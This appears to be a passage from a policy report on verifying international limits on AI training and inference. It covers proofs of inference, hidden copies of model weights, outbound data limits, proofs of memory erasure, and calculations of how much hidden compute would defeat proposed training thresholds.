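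Generating the proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with ordinary software. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that the comparison is with processing prompts. Writing replies uses a GPU less efficiently, so the multiple for a whole exchange would probably be lower. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf. According to Anthropic, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve takes about 9 seconds.

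Proving every reply would take too much computation for a large service, but a verifier could choose a random sample after the replies had gone out. By the earlier sampling formula, if 1 per cent of replies came from an undeclared model, a sample of 230 would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. One H100 could generate 230 proofs of 1,024 tokens each in about 36 minutes. The verifier would have to sample from a complete list of replies, perhaps compiled with network taps at the edge of the data centre, because replies missing from the list could not be selected.

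### What a valid proof leaves open

FlashProve doesn't yet work on ordinary services. It proves the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always chooses the highest-scoring token, whereas commercial services normally use decimal numbers and some randomness. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number version's choices at every token. An honest company running its service normally could therefore fail an exact check. FlashProve has a looser setting that accepts some differences, but passing it gives less assurance about where the text came from.

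The prototype also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time and only "mixture-of-experts" models, which use part of their weights for each token. Infobae reports that the prototype hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. The researchers verified the protocol's security properties using Lean, a program for checking mathematics, but Help Net Security notes that they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all match.

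*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's follow-up, tries to remove the mismatch with ordinary services. The model runs as usual, and the provider later proves that a random sample of the calculations was correct, within a tolerance for rounding. In a test on a 600-million-parameter model, generating a proof took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as writing the reply. At the default settings, the guarantee covers only cases where at least half of the computation or half of the tokens break the rules. Lowering that threshold to 10 per cent would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and 6.6 times as much work.

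For an agreement between states, the choice between these methods depends largely on where the weights may go. If both sides trusted a shared data centre, the developer could load the weights there and the verifier could use fingerprints that take little compute, such as TOPLOC's. Cryptographic proofs are more useful if the weights must never leave the developer's machines, or if thousands of customers and evaluators want to check replies for themselves.

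A proof of inference shows that certain weights produced a reply. Even a perfect proof would not show how the developer trained the model, including what data and how much compute the training used. To check that, the verifier would need a training record whose final checkpoint led to the same weights. In Anthropic's test, FlashProve's commitment was to a compressed copy of Llama 4 Maverick, so the verifier would also have to check the compression, perhaps by repeating it.

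A proof also does not reliably show how much compute the reply took. Song cites work from 2026 on weights that satisfy a proof but need far less computation than the model's size implies. A developer using such weights could overstate its inference compute in the use account and leave chip-hours free for undeclared work.

A proof also covers only the reply it accompanies. It would still be valid if the company used a second, more capable model internally and never told the verifier about it.

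## Can hidden copies of models and datasets be ruled out?

An undeclared second model could be a copy of one that the company declared or promised to delete. The stock account that helps to find missing chips does not work here, because copying a file leaves the original intact. Inspectors can find that a data centre is 1,000 chips short, but after someone copies the weights, they find the same file as before, with the same fingerprint. They also can't rely on a count of every copy ever made, because any computer that can read the file can make another.

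The copies are also small. Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters. If each takes up 8 bits, or one byte, then

> 1.05 × 10<sup>12</sup> parameters × 1 byte ≈ 1 terabyte

A copy of a model's weights can fit on one portable drive. Datasets can be larger, but they are still easy to hide. At roughly 4 bytes of text per token, 10 trillion tokens take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, and a specialised collection of 1 billion tokens takes up only 4 gigabytes. Stored drives are also harder to detect than a covert data centre because they don't need power or cooling.

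A verifier generally can't rule out hidden copies. Harack and colleagues call it "extremely difficult" to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no copy exists, because it would probably find nothing even if one did. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has kept an undeclared copy, and its checks would find such a copy 10 per cent of the time. If the checks find nothing, the probability falls only to about 47 per cent.

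The verifier can still establish narrower claims:

| Method | What it can show, if it works |
|---|---|
| Custody records | Since the records began, the monitored machines have held these weights only at the listed times |
| Limits and logs on outgoing data | Since monitoring began, no more than a stated amount of unexplained data has left this site through the monitored connections |
| Proof of erasure | At the time of the test, this device had overwritten a stated share of its memory |
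| Staff interviews | The people questioned did not reveal an undeclared copy |
| Control of chips | Nobody can run or train the model above a stated scale outside the monitored facilities |

The first three methods provide no evidence about a copy made before the checks began and kept elsewhere. They are much more useful for a model trained from the start inside a monitored building, because the verifier can track its weights from the first day.

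### Following the weights

A custody record lists every place the weights have been. Harack and colleagues describe two parts of such a system. One is a model registry, a database that holds each model's fingerprint, creator, test results and training compute. The other is a ledger on each chip that records the fingerprint of every model the chip loads into memory and the time of loading. The verifier can read the ledger later.

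The ledger is only as reliable as the chip that writes it, and Harack and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could secure it without relying on the chip's secret key. They suggest an alternative in which the verifier sends chips frequent, unpredictable challenges that a chip can answer quickly only if the declared model is already in memory. Chips should ideally answer within about 50 milliseconds, whereas loading a large model takes at least several seconds. Challenging all the declared chips at once would prevent one chip from answering for another. Nobody has yet designed a suitable challenge.

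Both methods cover models that chips have loaded. A file on a backup drive is not in any chip's memory, so the verifier also needs records of storage. The operator would supply most of these records, unless network taps cover the storage system.

### Limiting what leaves the building

Although no quantity goes missing when someone copies a file, the copy has to leave the building somehow. A verifier can therefore keep an account of outgoing data. If it can't explain some of the traffic, the time in which a full copy could have left is

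> time = size of the file ÷ rate of unexplained outgoing data

Without limits, an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry the 1-terabyte model out in 14 minutes. If the data centre only needs to send customers 1 million tokens a second, or about 4 megabytes, the parties could limit its outgoing traffic to that rate. Sending the model out would then use the whole allowance for three days. If the verifier could explain 99 per cent of the traffic, sending a full copy through the remaining 1 per cent would take about 300 days. An 8-gigabyte model would take only a little over two days at that rate, so the method protects large models much better than small ones.

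Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep weights inside a data centre through strong security and then monitor that data centre closely. They also propose limiting the capacity of connections between groups of chips and the outside, so that these connections can carry text but not the data that chips exchange in a training run spread over several sites. This limit would also slow down copying.

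Harack and colleagues call a boundary that data can't cross unnoticed a "digital perimeter". To create one, the operator could cut the data centre off from outside networks. It could pass all traffic through devices that log it for the verifier, both at the edge of the building and around groups of chips inside. It could also encrypt everything that leaves with two keys, one for each side. Somebody might still copy the encrypted file, but neither side could read it without the other's help. This would be awkward for a public service, since customers need replies they can read.

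All these versions assume that inspectors have checked the equipment inside and that guards control who goes in and out, since someone could carry a copy out on a portable drive without using the network. Even then, Harack and colleagues regard the perimeter as imperfect. The verifier would see what data leaves the data centre but not how the operator produced it, so the verifier might not recognise model weights that had been converted into another form.

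Copies could also be stolen. According to Harack and colleagues, experts do not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. A company could truthfully declare every copy it knew of while a foreign intelligence service held another.

### What a proof of erasure covers

Suppose a state agrees to delete a model. If the weights are on a drive, inspectors can watch a shredder destroy it. For a device that the verifier can reach only through a network, computer scientists have developed proofs of secure erasure, mainly to clear malicious software from cheap connected devices. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, describe the earliest, which Perito and Tsudik proposed in 2010:

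1. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory.
2. The device stores the data, overwriting what was there.
3. The device calculates a hash of all the data, using the last bits it received as a key. It can't start until those bits arrive, so it has to keep everything that came before them.
4. The verifier, which knows the data, checks the answer.

If the answer is correct, the device had no room left for its old contents. In later protocols, the verifier sends only a short random number, which the device uses to calculate a table that fills its memory. The verifier then asks for random entries and requires quick answers.

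Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three small devices with 138 to 440 kilobytes of memory. The protocols worked, although slow devices could need several seconds. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, at least 180,000 times as much. In one protocol, the work grows with the square of the memory, so the protocol would take more than 30 billion times as long on a chip of the same speed. In others, the work grows in proportion to the memory, which is more practical. But these tests don't show that those protocols would be secure on an AI chip.

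Most of the older protocols also assume that the device can't get help. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues point out in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) that the test is worthless if another device can calculate the answer. Their protocols require only that communication with the other device be relatively slow. The verifier times a series of short exchanges, which leaves the device too little time to contact another one.

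The guarantee then covers only part of the memory. In an example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, 71 timed exchanges can show that a device erased 90 per cent of its 8 kilobytes of memory, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheating device would pass. If an H100 erased the same share, the remaining 8 gigabytes could hold a model with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on an H100. They filled 60 gigabytes of its memory with random data, then sent challenges at unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart. Each challenge required the chip to calculate a hash using the stored data. When the data were in the computer's main memory instead of the chip's own, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. When the researchers also ran a language model with 72 billion parameters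 on the chip, it pushed some of the random data out of the chip's memory, and the answers were visibly slower.

The verifier doesn't have to trust the chip or the computer around it to use the test. While the checks continue, the test can indicate that no more than about 20 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory are free for other work. However, Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and they do not claim it is cryptographic proof. Their method can identify the type of chip but can't tell one H100 from another, so a second H100 might respond instead. The weights could also be stored on a disk in the same room.

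Finally, any proof of erasure, however good, covers only one device at one time. A company could erase that device and pass the test while keeping a copy, made the previous week, on a drive in another country.

### Asking the people who would know

Interviews can reveal copies made before monitoring began. An engineer may remember an old backup, or a colleague who took a copy to a new job. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for verifying many kinds of claims, including claims about models. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a few loyal accomplices might stay silent or lie convincingly.

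Copying a file takes far fewer people than running a covert data centre. In the earlier invented example, a facility with 200 staff had an 87 per cent chance of exposure within a year. On the same assumptions, the chance is 1 per cent if one person copies the weights and tells nobody. Interviews are therefore better at finding copies that many people use than copies that one person has stored for later.

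### Deletion orders and forgotten vials

Regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, issued such an order against Everalbum, the developer of a photo app called Ever. The company had to delete models and algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) thought this was the first FTC settlement to require a company to delete both improperly obtained data and what it had developed from them. As proof, Everalbum had to give the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had made these deletions.

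The order that the FTC (2023) sought against Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in its shops, also covered copies held by third parties. According to the FTC's announcement, the company had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. HIPAA Journal reported that Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the images and 60 days to identify the third parties that had received them and tell them to delete them.

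An instruction to delete a file is not evidence that the recipient deleted it, and a company can instruct only the recipients it knows about. The FTC's complaint also alleged that Rite Aid carried out many security assessments of its service providers orally and had no supporting documents. A company with such poor records might struggle to list everyone who had its data.

A sworn statement about copies gives some assurance within one country because a court can punish anyone who signs a false one, but no such court can punish a government that lies to a rival. The statement is also reliable only if the signer knows where all the copies are.

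The history of smallpox shows that an honest party may not know whether it still holds copies. After vaccination eradicated the disease, governments destroyed their stocks of the virus or handed them over. From the mid-1980s, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union (later Russia), were supposed to hold any. On 1 July 2014, staff preparing to move a US Food and Drug Administration laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s, in a storage room. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the virus in two of them could still grow.

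For about thirty years, inspectors could have confirmed what the two official smallpox laboratories held without finding the vials in Bethesda. Nobody seems to have hidden those vials deliberately. Files are even easier to lose track of, since computer systems make backups automatically and employees keep old drives. An undeclared copy may therefore be a violation or an oversight, and inspectors may not be able to tell which from the file itself. An agreement could let parties report forgotten copies without penalty, so that whoever finds one has less reason to keep quiet.

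### Weights that anyone can download

Searching for hidden copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published the weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, the model in Anthropic's FlashProve test, for anyone to download. At 8 bits per parameter, its 400 billion parameters take up about 400 gigabytes. Meta could remove the file from its own site, but it could not recall copies that other people had downloaded or passed on.

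An agreement can restrict future releases, but no one could verify a ban on possessing weights that are already public. The verifier has to assume that every inspected party has them, so any remaining control has to apply to the chips used to run or further train the models.

### Do copies matter without chips?

Model weights can't be used until someone loads them onto chips, so if the verifier can account for the chips, the parties might reasonably accept some doubt about hidden copies. Whether they should depends on what someone could do with a hidden copy.

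The argument is convincing for large-scale use. Suppose someone runs a hidden copy of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters. The weights would fill the memory of 14 H100s, so two ordinary servers with eight H100s each could hold them. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, each token takes about 2.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations. At a third of their rated speed, the 16 chips could generate roughly 5,000 tokens a second. A large public service producing 5 million tokens a second would need about 16,000 chips, and satellites could probably detect a facility that size if nobody tried to conceal it.

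Large-scale further training also needs many chips. Training the same model on another trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. If each H100 achieved 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second, 10,000 of them could finish in about 18 days, while 16 would need 31 years for the arithmetic alone. It would also be hard to train a large model on a hidden dataset without many chips.

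However, controlling chips gives little protection against modest use. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, far below what a search for covert facilities can detect. At 5,000 tokens a second, they would produce more than 300 million words a day, which could be plenty for a small research team. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens of new data would take the 16 chips about 27 hours of arithmetic, although they might need a memory-saving method.

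A small model can run on a good laptop. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes. No plausible chip registry would cover every laptop, so if a model of that size were dangerous, controlling AI chips would not stop people from using a copy.

A hidden copy can also become more useful over time. It doesn't wear out, and an agreement that slows the development of new models would also make the copy obsolete more slowly. Meanwhile, if the world's stock of compute doubled every nine months, as quarterly chip sales have been doing, it would be 16 times as large after three years. If a verifier could not account for 0.1 per cent of the stock, the missing compute would amount to about 20,000 H100-equivalents at the start and more than 320,000 at the end. A state that could barely run its hidden copy when it signed the agreement might be able to run it on a large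 scale before the agreement expired.

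## How much hidden compute would defeat a given limit?

A verifier that can't account for 10,000 chips needs to know what they could do before anyone found them. If the agreement sets a training threshold, the verifier can convert the missing chips into time:

> time to reach the threshold = threshold ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second for each chip)

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the rated speed of an H100 as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips spend part of a real training run waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP a second, about 40 per cent of the rated speed. Ten thousand hidden H100s would then do 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a second and reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

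| Hidden H100s | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 60,000 | 12 hours | 5 days | 48 days | 16 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

The row for 60,000 chips is based on a company with a million H100-equivalents and the 6 per cent error that Dean and Larsen expect from a future audit. In the earlier example of a country with a million chips, inspectors could reliably find a diversion of 93,000 chips or more using ordinary records, and 4,100 or more using serial numbers. The 93,000 chips could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in three days and 10<sup>27</sup> in ten months. The 4,100 chips would need ten weeks to reach 10<sup>25</sup> and 19 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>.

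These times assume that all the hidden chips work on one run without interruption and are connected by fast links. A run spread over many sites would be less efficient, though perhaps not by much. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres, which would cost 30 per cent more than a single site, and think a state would willingly pay that. The times also exclude the experiments and failed attempts that usually precede a final run, so a covert project would need more compute than the table implies. But Scher and colleagues assume that chips could train with 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, which is about 2.5 times as fast as 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second. The real times could therefore be several times longer or shorter.

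### Limits that differ a thousandfold

That uncertainty is small compared with the differences between the proposed thresholds. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four specify a limit on training. The strictest comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

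| Proposal | Forbids training above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Time for 10,000 hidden H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Not specified | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 8 years |

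The last column makes the two most permissive proposals look easier to verify than they are. Both require a licence for runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a secret run of that size would already be a violation, and 10,000 hidden chips could finish it in 29 days.

A threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and compute for such models has grown about fivefold a year. When that report appeared, a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would therefore have left developers some room to grow, while a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would have forced them to train much smaller models than they already had.

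Scher and colleagues chose the lower figure because they expect models below it to be safe with mid-2025 algorithms and wanted a margin for later improvements. They call their numbers guesses. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

A covert project can also start from an existing model. By the same paper's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft agreement therefore has a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on post-training (further training of a finished model). Ten thousand hidden H100s would pass that limit in seven hours, and 16 would pass it in about six months.

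### Why monitor sixteen chips?

Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in declared, monitored facilities. Satellites begin to miss facilities as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than 600 times that limit.

The limit follows from the training thresholds. Under the paper's faster assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, above which training needs approval, and two years to reach the ban at 10<sup>24</sup>. (At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second per chip, these times become 18 days and five years.) The limit would also affect almost no private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce.

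Scher and colleagues don't expect to find such small clusters from space. They think 10,000 chips in one place are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For small clusters they rely on each country's own government, which can read distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, send the police to investigate and make owners report their chips. International inspectors would oversee the process.

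Bringing chips together under monitoring could work well in a country whose government wants to find them. It is much weaker if the government is hiding them, and the paper concedes that it may not give enough assurance in that case. The verifier would then depend on intelligence, insiders and inspections of suspected sites.

The more permissive proposals, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, would require licences above a processing speed of 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a second (Miotti and colleagues) or 10<sup>18</sup> (Aguirre). If these figures refer to rated 16-bit speed, they correspond to about 100 and 1,000 H100s, still well below what satellites can reliably find.

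Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. An audit error of 6 per cent therefore becomes more serious as companies grow.

### Better algorithms shrink the tolerable number

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, which they call algorithmic progress. If the compute required falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP now would take about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> next year and 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> the year after. To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the number of hidden chips they could tolerate would fall with it:

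> tolerable chips after *t* years = tolerable chips now ÷ (yearly improvement)<sup>*t*</sup>

Scher and Thiergart use a threefold rate, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, training that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The choice of estimate makes an enormous difference to a verifier that can tolerate 10,000 hidden chips today:

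| Yearly improvement | Tolerable chips after two years | Time until only 16 chips are tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2,500 | 9 years |
| 3× | 1,100 | 6 years |
| 6× | 280 | 3.6 years |
| 60× | 3 | 19 months |

The estimates vary partly because capability is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale and estimates how much capability rose each year among models trained with similar compute. The estimated rise ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4.

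A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefit of both changes depends on the scale of training, and developers were increasing compute about fourfold a year, so some of what looked like steady progress in algorithms may have come from larger training runs.

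That would help a verifier, because if an agreement stopped training runs from growing, some of the measured progress might stop too, and a covert project with few chips would gain less than the usual rates suggest. However, the evidence relies partly on extrapolation, so the parties would be unwise to set a limit that is safe only if the evidence is right.

Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate. A verifier might learn of another such invention only after someone has used it.

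Chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. Together with threefold annual algorithmic progress, this would cut the electricity needed for a given capability almost fivefold a year. A job that needs a 10 MW building now would need only about 0.4 MW in two years, and the building would then look like many ordinary businesses. A covert project would benefit from more efficient chips only if it could get new ones, which is another reason to track chips from the factory.

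### Capability that needs no more training

A training threshold doesn't cover the abilities that a model gains after training. "Reasoning" models do better on hard problems when they generate more text before answering, so their owners can improve the results by using more compute for inference. None of that compute counts towards the limit, because Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises the model's parameters, and answering a question doesn't change them. If 10,000 H100s ran inference for a year at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second each, they would do about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than 100 times the proposed limit on training.

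Barnett suggests this gap may be manageable if dangerous results require a lot of inference, because only large clusters could supply it and the verifier would already be monitoring those. The verifier would then have to check what each model was doing, which is harder than checking whether the chips were training.

Sixteen chips can run even a very large model, so monitoring large clusters would not help if a model were dangerous even with modest use. Both MIRI papers argue for stopping before anyone trains such a model, because afterwards 16 hidden chips could be enough to defeat the limit.

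### A significant quantity of compute

Nuclear inspectors have official standards for how much missing material matters and how soon they must notice. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009), a paper on monitoring reactors, quotes the goal of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is an amount large enough that inspectors can't rule out somebody making a nuclear explosive from it. For plutonium it is 8 kg, according to *Nuclear Reactor Safeguards and Monitoring with Antineutrino Detectors*.

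The deadline for detecting a loss depends on the conversion time, which is the IAEA's estimate of how long someone would need to turn the missing material into a weapon. For plutonium in spent fuel, this is about one to three months. Inspectors who discovered the loss a year later might be too late to prevent a weapon, even if they measured the loss perfectly.

AI has no agreed equivalent, but a verifier could work backwards from the training threshold. The parties have to find the hidden chips and stop them before the run is complete, so

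> significant quantity = threshold ÷ (useful FLOP per second for each chip × time to detect and respond)

Suppose that detection and response together take 120 days, which is also how long Scher and colleagues would give countries to bring their clusters into declared facilities. The significant quantity would then be as follows, in H100s:

| Training threshold today | Significant quantity today | After two years, at 3× a year | After two years, at 6× a year |
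|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 240 | 27 | 7 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2,400 | 270 | 67 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 24,000 | 2,700 | 670 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 240,000 | 27,000 | 6,700 |

The last two columns assume that the parties lower the threshold each year to keep the same capability out of reach. If satellites can find undisguised facilities as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, satellite detection could be enough to protect a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> or 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today. After two years of threefold annual progress, it could protect only the 10<sup>27</sup> limit, and after two years of sixfold annual progress, it could not protect any of the limits. These results assume that the chips are all in one facility, but 24,000 chips could also be split among several smaller ones that satellites might miss. For the stricter limits, the verifier has to rely on chip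 records, domestic enforcement and insiders from the beginning.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a chip becomes more useful for training as algorithms improve, while a kilogram of plutonium doesn't become more useful for making weapons every year. An AI agreement would therefore have to keep revising its significant quantity of compute, perhaps without reliable information about what the latest methods could do.

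Somebody can misuse a chip without removing it from a declared data centre, so an AI agreement needs to define a significant quantity in chip-hours as well as in chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. The data centre in the earlier example had 3 million unexplained chip-hours in one month, 4 per cent of its total and enough for four such runs.

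Detecting a violation late would do less good for AI training than for nuclear material. Inspectors can take away diverted plutonium, but seizing a finished model may not remove every copy of its weights. They therefore have to detect a training run before it ends. Scher and colleagues would require a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours of an approved challenge. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete a third of a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

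Declared chips create a similar problem if a country openly leaves the agreement. With a million H100s, it could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 42 minutes and 10<sup>27</sup> in 29 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying existing chips and the factories that make them might lengthen this time to a decade or more. They decided against it because it would stop people from using existing AI models, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement instead.

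### MIRI's plan to keep covert projects small and slow

MIRI's proposal is designed to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. It doesn't depend on finding every chip, because it aims to leave any covert project without enough chips, methods and people to build such an AI.

The halt MIRI wants could last decades, so it needs limits on methods. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, ten years of progress would cut it by a factor of 59,000. Training that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would then take about 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which one H100 could do in 12 hours, so counting chips would no longer offer protection.

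Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways to train outside monitored facilities. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need the inspectors' approval and could use only techniques on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar technique in the code, they would have evidence of forbidden research.

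Inspectors would check for secret research by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and stationing auditors inside high-risk organisations. MIRI considers this feasible because few people can advance the state of the art. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical. Barnett adds that a government might find it hard to recruit leading researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

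*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, from whistleblower rewards to automated code reviews. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed would fall only threefold in ten years, instead of 59,000-fold.

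That calculation is optimistic. Scher calls the figure speculative, and progress may not slow in proportion to effort, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. If a tenth of the effort still produced half the yearly progress (on a logarithmic scale), the compute needed would fall 243-fold over ten years. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could then do what takes 24,000 today.

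### When a small project might be enough

The main objection to MIRI's plan is that inventing a better method may take very little compute. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, to develop. Such experiments would fit within the 16-chip limit, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

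An idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one. Developers say they need larger runs to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, and under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, those runs would either take place in front of inspectors or need many hidden chips. This makes a covert project slower and easier to notice, but it helps less against a new approach to AI that needs little compute at any scale. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not hold if such an approach succeeded.

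AI systems that do research would further weaken the plan, which relies on human experts being scarce. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A project with a capable research model could run more copies of it instead of recruiting well-known scientists. Inspectors could monitor these models more closely than human researchers without raising the same legal objections, but only on chips they knew about. Scher and colleagues wrote that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they were judging the models of 2025, which were not obviously capable of such research.

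Delay also has lasting effects. Barnett considers the spread of chips difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Governments can collect chips that have spread too widely, at great expense, but they can't make researchers forget a published method.

The size of covert project that other countries can tolerate depends on what the project would gain by succeeding. Scher and colleagues argue that whoever built a superintelligence and kept control of it might gain unrivalled economic, military and technological power. If so, the first to succeed could keep its lead permanently, and detecting the project afterwards would help little. They also think a superintelligence nobody controlled could cause human extinction. Either risk would give other countries reason to tolerate far fewer missing chips than if the violator stood to gain only a better commercial product.

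A project with a few thousand chips might not gain such a lead. If its rivals discovered it in time, they could abandon the agreement and resume training with perhaps a thousand times as much compute. Scher and Thiergart note that developers with more compute tend to stay ahead when everyone has access to the same methods. The rivals' advantage would be much smaller if the covert project had a method they lacked, or if its model was already improving itself faster than they could restart.

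The Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure would be too many for their agreement. They still expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

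## How sure must the parties be, and what will they reveal to get there?

A verifier can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. With the same evidence, making one error less likely makes the other more likely, as in the chip account.

The United States faced this choice under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which it signed with the Soviet Union in 1974. The treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Americans estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the estimates had a "factor-of-2" uncertainty, meaning that for a test of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. If the United States had announced a violation whenever an estimate exceeded a fixed level, that spread implies the following error rates:

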